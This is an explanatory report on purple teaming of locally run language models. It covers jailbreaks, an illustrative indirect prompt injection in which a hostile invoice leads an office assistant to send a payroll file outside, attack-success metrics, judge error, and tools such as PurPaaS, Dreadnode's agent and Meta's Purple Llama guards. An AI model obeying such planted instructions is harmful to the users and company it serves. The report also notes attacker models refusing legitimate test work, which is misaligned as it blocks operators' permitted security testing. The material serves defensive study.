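# Purple Teaming of Locally Deployed Language Models: Combining Attack and Defence Agents in Security Assessment

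## What purple teaming means for a model run locally

Purple teaming is a form of security assessment in which attackers and defenders work together and learn from each other's results. The attackers, or red team, look for ways into a system. The defenders, or blue team, try to detect and stop them, then repair what failed before the red team tries again. The practice developed in network security. Developers and researchers have since applied it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, and software now often does the work of one or both teams.

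Developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and much testing consists of attempts to get past those refusals. A company that runs a model on its own server also has to protect the files, passwords and network that the model may be able to use. It is an open question how much the model's refusals reveal about the security of these resources, and purple teaming is one way to gather evidence.

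### Red, blue and purple in network security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours red and blue to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on the mental health of people who do red teaming, attributes the colour red to this Soviet association. In both accounts, members of one's own side play the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s, using red teams to assess classified systems.

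A present-day red team imitates a likely attacker, from the first scan of a network to the theft of data. Blue work covers a wider range of tasks, which *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) groups by the six functions of a widely used American framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines a blue team either as the group that defends an organisation against mock attackers over a period of time, or as a group that examines a customer's network and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives. Miessler (2016) wrote his own definitions in *The Difference Between Red, Blue, and Purple Teams* because he found people confused about all three terms.

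Purple teaming has a legal definition, at least in European finance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines it as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". The regulation covers tests in which hired testers attack the live systems of a bank or insurer for at least twelve weeks. The blue team does not know about the test, because a warning would make staff more alert than usual. Purple teaming mostly comes afterwards, when the two sides exchange reports, replay the attack step by step, and then try routes that the testers could not finish the first time.

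The European Central Bank (ECB) published its first guidance on purple teaming in August 2022, after more than 75 tests, because participants had asked for it. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), requires the joint exercise within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase and treats its results as input to the repair plan. It allows collaboration during the covert phase only as a last resort. In one form, called "catch-and-release", the defenders spot the testers, report the sighting over an agreed channel, and then unblock the account or machine so that the test can continue. The ECB states that purple teaming does not replace the covert attack.

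Security vendors describe purple teaming as a more ambitious, continuous loop in which each team's output becomes the other's input. In a contributed article in The Hacker News (2026), an engineer at the security company Picus describes this loop and writes that almost nobody runs it. According to the engineer, findings sit in unread messages and tickets, or wait while someone rewrites a red team script for the blue team. Picus promotes automation, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. Still, slow handoffs between people are a plausible reason to give both roles to software.

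### The words move to language models

Meta applied the term "purple teaming" to language models in December 2023. Its *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) attributes the concept to cybersecurity and announces shared tests and a guard model (a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs) for developers who build on open models.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to a search for flaws in the model, with little attention to the application around it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that it favours risks that are easy to measure, fit a compliance requirement or have caused public controversy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about network red teams. None of the network papers reported an attack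 on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. The split is clear in the published work, though papers are an imperfect sample of what companies do in private.

In the automated form, a red agent (a program or model) generates attacks on a target model, and a blue agent takes a defensive role. Secrecy is mostly unnecessary because there are no staff whose vigilance the exercise could measure. The exercise is therefore easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the company would notice a real attack.

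### When the operator holds the weights

A language model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Local deployment means running such a model on hardware the operator controls, such as a laptop, a machine in the basement or a rented server. The operator also needs serving software, such as Ollama or vLLM, to load the weights and answer requests.

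The provider of a hosted model sees every request and can filter traffic, suspend an account or replace the model with a better-behaved one. With a local model, nobody does any of this unless the operator sets it up. However, the operator's assessors can do things that customers of a hosted service rarely can: log everything, look inside the model, run thousands of attacks overnight and retrain the model on the ones that worked. They can also hold the version fixed, so that a difference between two tests comes from the repair and not from a provider's update.

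An attacker who downloads the same model has most of these advantages too. He can rehearse unobserved against his own copy for as long as he likes, then use only the attacks that work. He can also make or find a version altered so that it no longer refuses requests, sometimes called "abliterated". Sinha and colleagues write that developers of open models must defend against people with full access to the model's internals, and cannot fix a vulnerability once the model is released.

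A company running an open-weight model is better placed than the developer in that it can repair or replace its own copy, even though it cannot recall anyone else's. If an attacker removes the refusals from a copy on a laptop, the model on the company's server is unaffected. However, the company's own refusals become less useful as a barrier, because someone who only wants harmful text can get it without breaking into the company's assistant. The remaining harm specific to the deployment is what an attacker can do with the data and systems the assistant can access.

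### An assistant on a company server

Suppose a company installs an open-weight model on a server in its own office, and staff use it through a chat page. The assistant can search the shared document store, which includes invoices and letters from outside the company. It can also run commands on the server under its own account, for example to convert a file or compile a report.

Two kinds of attack on it differ in the user's role. A jailbreak is an input with which the user, acting as the attacker, gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, an employee who wants working malicious code disguises the request until the model complies. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in documents or tool results that a model reads while doing a legitimate task. For example, a supplier sends an invoice with concealed text addressed to the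 assistant. When an employee in accounts asks for a summary of the month's invoices, the assistant treats the concealed text as an instruction and sends a payroll file to an outside address. This employee has done nothing wrong and is a victim of the attack, along with the company.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote a post to distinguish them. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on the blog maxime.sh, uses his definitions. Jailbreaking subverts the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application, and an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else. Willison (2023) pointed out at the time that Meta's guide accompanying Purple Llama confused the two by describing prompt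 injection as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is jailbreaking. The confusion persists in reference material. According to Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of top risks for language-model applications groups the two together.

The distinction matters for defence because refusal training targets forbidden content, and the invoice attack may contain none. Sending a file is an ordinary task for an office assistant, and so is opening the payroll folder on the right day for the right person. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) makes the general point that with agents (models that plan, keep a memory and use tools), harm can come from a combination of actions, each of which the system allows.

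Model-level safety is therefore distinct from system-level security. Model-level safety is how the model responds to harmful or hostile input. System-level security is whether the whole deployment, including its tools, credentials, network and storage, prevents harm whatever the model outputs. Either can exist without the other. The company's model might refuse every request for malicious code and still send the payroll file to a stranger. Or it might be fooled by the invoice and issue the command to send the file, but the command would fail because the server blocks outbound connections. Sinha and colleagues state the general principle that safe components can form a vulnerable system, and that insecure components can form a secure one if the right controls surround them.

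Chu goes further and claims as a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent has zero power to detect an attack at another. That seems too strong as a guide to practice. The theorem concerns seven layers that Chu defines as having separate trust boundaries, and the layers of a real deployment are less cleanly separated. If the company trains its model to distrust instructions inside documents, fewer bad commands should reach the server. The running example requires only the weaker claim that nobody should count on a control at one layer to catch what goes wrong at another.

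### Three rates, with invented numbers

The results of purple teaming experiments are mostly shares of test cases. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks that the system completes while an attack is present.

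Suppose the company tests its assistant on 40 ordinary tasks and the assistant completes 34. Benign utility is 34/40, or 85%. The company then runs 50 tasks in which one of the documents contains a hostile instruction. The attacker's goal is met in 12 of them, so the ASR is 24%. The user's task is completed in 30, so utility under attack is 60%. These two percentages need not add up to 100%, because a case can count in both or in neither. In 5 of the 50 cases, the assistant delivers a correct summary but also leaks the file. These may be the worst cases, since the user sees nothing wrong. In another 13, the attack fails and the user's task is not completed either.

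A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but it also completes none of the 40 ordinary tasks and none of the 50 attacked ones. Readers who see only the ASR cannot tell this model from one that resists every attack and still completes its tasks.

| Invented test of the company assistant | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
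| Assistant as installed | 12/50 (24%) | 34/40 (85%) | 30/50 (60%) |
| Model that refuses everything | 0/50 (0%) | 0/40 (0%) | 0/50 (0%) |
| Assistant as installed, outbound connections blocked | 2/50 (4%) | 32/40 (80%) | 30/50 (60%) |

The model in the last row is the same as in the first and issues the same 12 hostile commands. Ten of them try to send data out and fail. The other two delete files on the server, which needs no network, and succeed. The network block also makes two ordinary tasks fail because they had to fetch something from the web. The ASR depends on the judge, the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. A judge based only on the model's commands would give 12 successes, or 24%, and one based on whether harm occurred would give 2, or 4%. The first figure measures model-level safety and the second measures system-level security, but papers call both ASR.

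Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an ASR describes one session and may not reproduce, so testers should repeat the run and look at the spread. They add that the ASR depends on the choice of attacks, so a banking chatbot needs banking-specific attacks, and rates from different applications are not comparable. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. With 12 successes in 50 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 37%. Even a low rate per attempt gives little assurance against an attacker who can keep trying. If each hostile invoice had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who sent 20 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

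### Four jobs that go by the name of blue

A red agent's job is fairly clear, but the term "blue agent" can refer to at least four jobs, which involve dealing with the invoice attack in quite different ways.

One role of the blue agent is to analyse attacks. It reads the logs of the 50 attacked cases, sorts the 12 successful attacks by cause and suggests repairs. This is close to NIST's second meaning of a blue team, the group that examines and recommends. The analysis alone changes none of the three rates, because somebody still has to act on the findings.

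Another defence is to filter traffic, usually with a guard model. Meta recommends checking all of a model's inputs and outputs. For the invoice attack, the filter must also check the text of the retrieved document, because the employee's question is harmless and would pass. Filters can miss attacks, which raises the ASR, or block legitimate work, which lowers benign utility. Srivastava and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between security risk and over-restriction.

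The blue side can also use adversarial training, in which the operator trains the model further on attacks that worked against it. This is practical here because the operator holds the weights. However, the model may generalise too broadly from these attacks and start to refuse legitimate work with documents, which would move it towards the second row of the table.

Finally, the blue side can restrict what the system can do. The company can give the assistant's account access to fewer folders, run its commands in an isolated environment, block outbound connections, or have a person approve every deletion. This is the only one of the four jobs that doesn't depend on a person or machine recognising hostile text. Restrictions also stop the assistant from doing some useful work, as the two failed web tasks show, but the operator can see in advance what will be lost and decide whether to accept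 it.

A company would want all four jobs done, but published pipelines often do only one and call it the blue side. PurPaaS gives two local models the roles of attacker and analyst, Purple Llama began on the defending side with a filter, and PIPETTE trains an agent on the attacks found against it. Defence also gets less attention in the wider literature. Of the 116 papers in Chu's survey, 64 are mainly about attacks and 18 about defences, though Chu notes that the search left out vendor advisories and conference talks, where some defensive work appears. Good results on one job don't reliably carry over to the others. For example, showing that a guard model catches nearly every hostile invoice doesn't establish which files the assistant's account can delete when one gets through.

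## PurPaaS: two local models in the roles of attacker and analyst

PurPaaS, short for Purple Teaming as a Service, is a small open-source program for testing language models on the user's own computer. One local model acts as the red agent and another as the blue agent, and the program displays their exchange on a web page. A developer who publishes on GitHub as dwain-barnes released the program in October 2024. In the README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *PurPaaS (Purple Teaming as a Service)* (2024), the developer promises a "comprehensive security assessment" without cloud services. That would suit a company that doesn't want to send its test prompts or its model's worst replies to an outside provider.

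### One test from start to finish

The user installs Ollama and downloads two models through it. PurPaaS comes without attack prompts, so the user must write or collect them and supply them in a CSV file, a plain-text table. The user then assigns the models their roles in the browser and starts the test. The red agent attempts injections, and the blue agent analyses them as they happen. OpenAI Swarm, a library for passing a conversation between agents, carries the messages, which the user can follow as a chat. At the end, PurPaaS displays an attack success rate, "defensive coverage metrics" and recommended fixes.

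These figures depend on details that the README omits, including what counts as a successful attack and which model or rule decides. Defensive coverage could mean the share of attacks that the blue agent detected, or the share for which it proposed a fix. The target model is also unclear. The README mentions only two models, and one listed feature lets the user "track blue team defensive responses", so the blue agent may be the model under attack, in which case its defence would consist of refusing. If the blue agent instead comments on another model's replies, its comments may determine the success rate. Replacing the blue model could change the reported rate either way, by changing the target in the first case or only the judge in the second.

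It is also unclear how much the red agent does on its own. The developer calls the attacks autonomous, but they start from the user's file. If the red agent sends the prompts as written, the attacks are static (written in advance and tried without adjustment), and the result depends largely on how good the user's prompts are. If it rewrites a prompt after a refusal, the test is harder for the target and the rate measures something different.

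### Analysis without repair

According to the README, the blue agent comments on attacks but doesn't defend against them, so it does only the analyst's job out of the four blue jobs. The README describes no step in which the blue agent changes a filter, the model's weights or an account's permissions, and none in which the red agent repeats an attack after a repair. A user could do all of this by hand between two runs, which would make the exercise purple teaming in the full sense.

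The Red Council, a later project also listed on Ecosyste.ms, automates that step. A judge model looks for breaches, and a blue agent responds to each one by rewriting the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The program then reruns the attack to "prove the fix works", in its developer's words. The rerun is better evidence than a recommendation, but it covers only the attack that prompted the fix, and the user would still need to measure benign utility.

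PurPaaS would be of little help with the hostile invoice. The README describes sending text to a model through Ollama, with no document store, tools or network connection for the model to misuse. A user could paste a fake invoice into the CSV file and see whether the model follows its instructions. That would test model-level safety, but it couldn't show whether the payroll file would be sent outside the company.

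In the README, the developer calls PurPaaS an alpha release with possibly unstable features and warns that results vary with the models chosen for each role. An agent that would write the final report, with prioritised vulnerabilities and recommendations, is only planned, although "detailed remediation recommendations" also appear among the existing features. In the copy that Ecosyste.ms last synced in May 2025, the latest code change dates from 4 November 2024, eight days after the repository was created. The README contains no results for any model, so this report can use PurPaaS as an example of a design but not as evidence of how secure local models are.

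### Dreadnode's red agent and its 85%

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a far more developed red agent but no blue agent. All three work at Dreadnode, a security company that sells access to the platform they describe. The operator states a goal in plain language, and an orchestrating model picks attack methods, writes the script, runs it and files the results.

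Their case study attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, which they accessed through the hosted service Groq rather than running it locally. The 68 goals covered harmful content and biased output. The agent used three iterative-adaptive attack methods. In each, an attacker model proposes a prompt, a judge model scores the target's reply between 0 and 1, and the attacker revises the prompt based on the score. The agent also tried disguises such as another language, an invented persona or an encoding. It completed 674 attacks in about three hours, using 7,727 trials, or roughly 11 per attack. The reported attack success rate was 85%.

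The paper's own table makes that figure hard to accept. The platform recorded 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, which is 85%. But it also classed the same attacks as 401 jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. Only 421 attacks were not refused, so at least 152 findings must come from refused attacks. The table lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, with scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which are probably the same cases. Counting only jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5%. The paper also gives rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. No weighted average of these can be 85%, so they presumably count something else, such as goals reached by at least one attempt.

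A rate of 59.5% is still bad for Llama Scout, if the judge's verdicts were correct. Kimi K2 Instruct both wrote the attacks and judged them, and Dheekonda and colleagues give no error rates for its verdicts. They acknowledge that such judges can overestimate severity, and their platform lets a person correct individual verdicts. They also acknowledge that a full assessment takes days and that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They give no timed comparison with human testers to support the title's claim of "weeks to hours".

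In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda also said that skilled people still do better at unfamiliar attacks and at social engineering that depends on context. He had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publishing the model's harmful outputs. The orchestrating agent sometimes refuses to compose a legitimate test because the model behind it mistakes the operator's goal for a harmful request. The team therefore chose a Kimi model as attacker and judge. Red Hat's testers ran into similar refusals from models they tried as attackers.

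These refusals can distort a report because they occur on the most sensitive subjects, such as self-harm or chemical weapons. If a category has no findings, the target may have resisted the attacks, or there may have been no attacks. A report should therefore list how many tests ran in each category.

### The other local tools

Most established tools combine a red agent with a judge. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, for repeated tests of an application, NVIDIA's garak for scanning a model for many known weaknesses, and Microsoft's PyRIT for security teams that want to script attacks over several turns of conversation. In *How to Red Team an Ollama Model*, Promptfoo's co-founder Webster explains how to use the program on a local model. It generates and runs attacks, grades the replies and suggests mitigations, such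 as input and output filters, which the user has to build. Cybonto's *OllaDeck* supplies tools for both sides, with PyRIT and garak in its red toolbox and largely general software for reading PDFs, recognising scanned text and drawing charts in its blue toolbox. Cybonto describes no automated exchange between the two toolboxes, so a person would have to transfer findings between them.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

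All of these tools need a judge to produce a success rate, and a judge can make two kinds of error. It can miss a real success, or it can mark a failed attack as a success. Let *p* be the true attack success rate. Let *s* be the judge's hit rate, the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes. On average, the report will show

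observed rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *s* is 0.90, *f* is 0.10, and 5% of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge catches 45 of the 50 successes but also flags 95 of the 950 failures as successes. The report would therefore list 140 successes, or 14%, and about two-thirds of them would be false.

| True success rate | Real successes flagged, per 1,000 attacks | False alarms, per 1,000 attacks | Rate in the report |
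|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14.0% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 74.0% |

This judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The errors matter especially when a team compares results before and after a repair. A repair that cuts the true rate from 5% to 1% removes four-fifths of the successful attacks, but the reported rate falls only from 14% to 10.8%. A team could easily dismiss the small drop as noise and discard a good defence.

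If *s* and *f* are known, the formula can be turned round:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives back 0.05. This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. It assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, so *s* must be larger than *f*. When *s* and *f* are close, the division magnifies small errors in them, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable.

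To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to label a sample of replies by hand and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample must contain real successes, to measure the hit rate, and real failures, to measure the false-alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out how large the sample should be. In one example, the judge has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and the observed rate is 30%. With about 200 labels, half successes and half failures, the confidence interval is less than 10 percentage points wide. The corrected rate is zero, so false alarms account for the whole 30%, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero.

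For the 5% example, 200 replies drawn at random would include about 10 real successes and 190 failures. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a corrected rate of 5%, plus or minus about 5 points, even if the automated test is so large that it adds no error. The 200 hand labels alone give 5%, plus or minus about 3 points. With rare successes and a judge this weak, the company would learn more from reading 200 replies than from correcting thousands of automated verdicts. The judge is still useful for finding examples to repair.

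A judge's error rates often change from one test to another, and when they do, a team can't save labour by reusing one calibration. When *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 hand-labelled attempts, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber security. A repair can also change the judge's errors by changing the style of the target's replies, so the team should label a fresh sample afterwards.

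### Small models as judges

A test that runs entirely on local hardware needs a local judge, and recent evidence on small judges is unfavourable. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models graded the same replies to jailbreak attempts as refusals, evasions, compliance or gibberish. In one set of 900 replies from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, the reference judge, a larger hosted model, labelled 128 as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B, a plausible choice for a laptop, labelled none as compliance. It agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies because most were plain refusals that were easy to recognise. Someone who checked only overall agreement might have accepted Llama's result that no attack had worked.

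Many of the attacks framed the harmful request as a story or a historical account, and Bin Safi attributes the failure to this framing. The small judge apparently matched the fictional or historical style to the description of an evasive answer and overlooked the harmful detail. Small models from three other developers made the same mistake to varying degrees, keeping 0, 5 and 42 of the 128 cases. The reference judge can also be wrong, but human annotators found more compliance than it did, which makes the small judges look worse.

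The correction formula doesn't work for a judge like this. Llama's hit rate and false-alarm rate on that set, measured against the reference, are both zero, so the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-facing agents, concludes more generally that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

Size alone doesn't explain the failures. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time and reasons before it answers, recovered 119 of the 128 cases. A local operator with somewhat better hardware therefore has a much better option. Bin Safi also proposes a simple check, which is to print how many replies the judge put in each category. If there are no compliant replies but a couple of hundred evasive ones, the evasive replies are worth reading.

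Results from another field are similar. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested seven open-weight models as judges of psychological safety in chatbots, and six failed. Some produced output that the software couldn't read. Others wrote well-formed verdicts but caught almost no safety failures, and one of these, Qwen3 8B, caught none.

Small judges can also err in the opposite direction, reporting jailbreaks that did not happen. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used Granite Guardian 2B, a small guard model, to judge repeated attempts at the same requests. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of the jailbreaks it reported were false, and these false alarms occurred in about 1.4% of replies. Even a rate this low matters because an automated attack typically continues until the judge reports a success. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 failed attempts would be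 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. Dreadnode's attacks averaged only 11 trials each, so the effect there would be smaller, but it would still raise the reported success rate.

Larger or purpose-built judges are not reliably accurate either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) combines judges that together missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates held elsewhere, a model that resisted every attack would appear to fail 38% of the time. The benchmark's developers advise against treating its absolute rates as precise, and grade each system relative to a fixed reference. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judges differed by about 30% in the success rate they gave for the same small open models, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B. The best evaluator in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) did far better, agreeing with human labels on 92.3% of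 one set of replies, with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%.

The judge's confidence does not reliably show which verdicts need checking. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) compared an automated classifier with human labels on replies from 12 models and found that the classifier's confidence was barely related to its agreement with people. Agreement was lowest on the models that attackers broke most often, which were small and sometimes replied incoherently. The paper recommends that people check at least 10% of replies in any safety test of a small model, including replies the classifier rated with high confidence. For a run the size of Dreadnode's, with one final reply per attack, that means reading about 67 replies.

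## Purple Llama: shared tests and guard models for open-weight models

Purple Llama is Meta's collection of free tools for developers who build on open-weight models. The attacking side can run its CyberSecEval tests on a model, and the defending side can install its guard models as filters around that model. According to a March 2025 copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, the tests carry the permissive MIT licence and the guard models carry the licences of Meta's Llama models, so a company can run all of them on its own server.

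### What CyberSecEval asks of a model

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the benchmark, measured how often models write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests and how often they help with cyberattacks. Only the second measurement concerns refusal. A model could refuse every request for malware and still give an honest programmer vulnerable code. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, warn that writers on code security often confuse the two measurements.

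For the insecure-code tests, Bhatt and colleagues built a detector with 189 rules covering 50 known types of weakness in eight programming languages, and ran it over open-source code. For each line it flagged, they asked the model under test either to continue the ten preceding lines or to follow an instruction that another model had written from the surrounding code. The same detector then checked the new code. A model's score is the share of its completions in which the detector finds nothing, so weaknesses outside the 189 rules don't affect the score.

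For the attack tests, security engineers wrote sentence fragments covering ten categories of attacker behaviour. A program combined the fragments and a Llama model varied the results to produce 1,000 prompts. The model under test answers each prompt three times, and a pattern matcher checks each answer for the wording of a refusal. If it finds none, one model describes what the answer would mean for an attack, and a second model judges whether the answer would help an attacker. A reply that begins with an apology but then helps anyway could therefore count as a refusal without reaching the second model.

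Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models available in 2023. On average, the models wrote insecure code in 30% of the tests and helped with 53% of the attack requests. Models that were better at coding tended to do worse on both.

CyberSecEval also comes with error rates for its scoring, which few of the tools for local testing provide. Bhatt and colleagues labelled samples by hand and found that 96% of the code the detector flagged was insecure, and that the detector caught 79% of the insecure code. For the attack tests, the figures were 94% and 84%. Both scorers missed more cases than they wrongly flagged, so the headline rates are probably too low. Multiplying the reported 30% rate for insecure code by 0.96 and dividing by 0.79 gives about 36%, and the same correction gives about 59% for help with attacks.

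It is less clear how much of that help the models should have refused. Bhatt and colleagues describe the requests as openly malicious, but in some of their examples the user claims to be a researcher or a security tester. A model could improve its score by refusing network security professionals. According to Meta's *Llama Protections*, the second version of the suite therefore added harmless prompts that sound malicious, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses them.

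*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) also added tests that are closer to the company assistant's situation. It has 500 prompts designed to make a model misuse its code interpreter, the tool it uses to run programs. It also has a set of prompt injections, and between 26% and 41% of them succeeded, depending on the model. The third version added spear phishing and autonomous attacks. The fourth also measures defensive skill. For example, *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests how well a model interprets records of what malicious software did in an isolated environment. A company could use these results to choose a blue agent for analysing attacks.

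A model's refusal rate on CyberSecEval isn't reliably comparable with its rate on another test. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious-coding prompts, including CyberSecEval, and found that none reported a statistic for how well its labellers agreed on what counts as a refusal. The sets also mix requests for information with requests for working code. In their own unpublished tests, 13 coding models refused nearly all of the requests for information but complied with matching requests for code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points more often. The mix of prompts alone could therefore change a model's refusal rate considerably.

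### How the guard models classify text

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, built from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the category. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as a score, and the operator can choose the score at which the filter blocks a message. The operator can also rewrite the categories without retraining the model. The original six are violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, drugs, self-harm, and criminal planning.

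Members of Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies, and Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of these for testing. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of flagged messages are unsafe and what share of unsafe messages the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.48 on these prompts, because 48% of them were unsafe.

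| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own set, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| Meta's own set, replies | 0.953 | 0.769 |
| OpenAI's set | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| ToxicChat, real conversations with chatbots | 0.626 | 0.588 |

Llama Guard had an advantage on Meta's set, since Meta wrote the categories and trained the model on similar examples. Its lead was much smaller on ToxicChat, and it was slightly behind on OpenAI's set. An operator also can't tell from the scores how many ordinary messages the filter would block. Suppose the company's staff send 10,000 messages a month, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also block about 100 legitimate messages. The company would have to measure how often this happens on its own traffic. Inan and colleagues add that they trained Llama Guard on English examples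 and that it may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection.

Prompt Guard checks text for signs of a jailbreak or a prompt injection, regardless of the text's subject. Meta's README distinguishes between the two, correcting the confusion that Willison criticised at the launch in *Announcing Purple Llama*. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* limits the classifier's input to 512 tokens, less than a page of English, and recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel.

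Splitting a text gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless piece in 200, and the month's invoices are split into 200 pieces. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that stopped the whole task at every alarm would get no invoice summary in most months, so it would do better to set aside the flagged invoice for a person to check.

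Code Shield applies the rules of CyberSecEval's detector to code as the model writes it. A model with Code Shield installed could therefore score very well on CyberSecEval's insecure-code test while still producing weaknesses that neither the test nor Code Shield can detect. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, combines Prompt Guard and Code Shield with AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to compare an agent's reasoning and planned actions with the user's request, and to flag actions that don't serve that request.

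### The invoice request with every guard switched on

Suppose the company installs all these checks around its assistant, and the employee in accounts again asks for a summary that includes the hostile invoice. The verdicts below are predictions based on each check's design.

| Check | What it receives | Expected verdict | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard on the request | The employee's question | Safe | The invoices |
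| Prompt Guard on the invoices | Pieces of invoice text | Malicious, if the wording resembles attacks it was trained on | The assistant's later actions |
| AlignmentCheck | The request and the assistant's planned steps | Suspicious, because a summary doesn't require sending payroll data | The account's permissions and the network rules |
| Code Shield | The command that would send the file | Probably acceptable, because sending a file is not a coding flaw | The reason for sending it |
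| Llama Guard on the reply | The finished summary | Safe | The file transfer |

Only Prompt Guard and AlignmentCheck have a good chance of stopping the theft. Prompt Guard has to scan the text that the software extracts from each invoice, because concealed text may not be visible on the page. The supplier can download Prompt Guard and reword the invoice until it passes. AlignmentCheck is harder to evade by rewording, because the transfer is still unrelated to the requested summary. However, it relies on a language model's judgement, and the attacker may be able to influence the reasoning it examines.

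Llama Guard is more useful against an employee who asks for malicious code. It can block the request or the reply even if the model never refuses, so an operator can use it to partly replace refusals that someone has removed from the weights. None of these guards limits which files the assistant's account can open or where the server can send data.

### Carrying results from the test to the filter

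Purple Llama has tools for both attack and defence, but running CyberSecEval only produces a score and leaves the filters unchanged. To use the results to improve the filters, the company would have to collect the attacks that got through, either add them as examples to Llama Guard's instructions or train it further on them, and then run the tests again. Inan and colleagues showed that both methods can work. A few examples per category raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's set from 0.847 to 0.872. After training on a fifth of ToxicChat's training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

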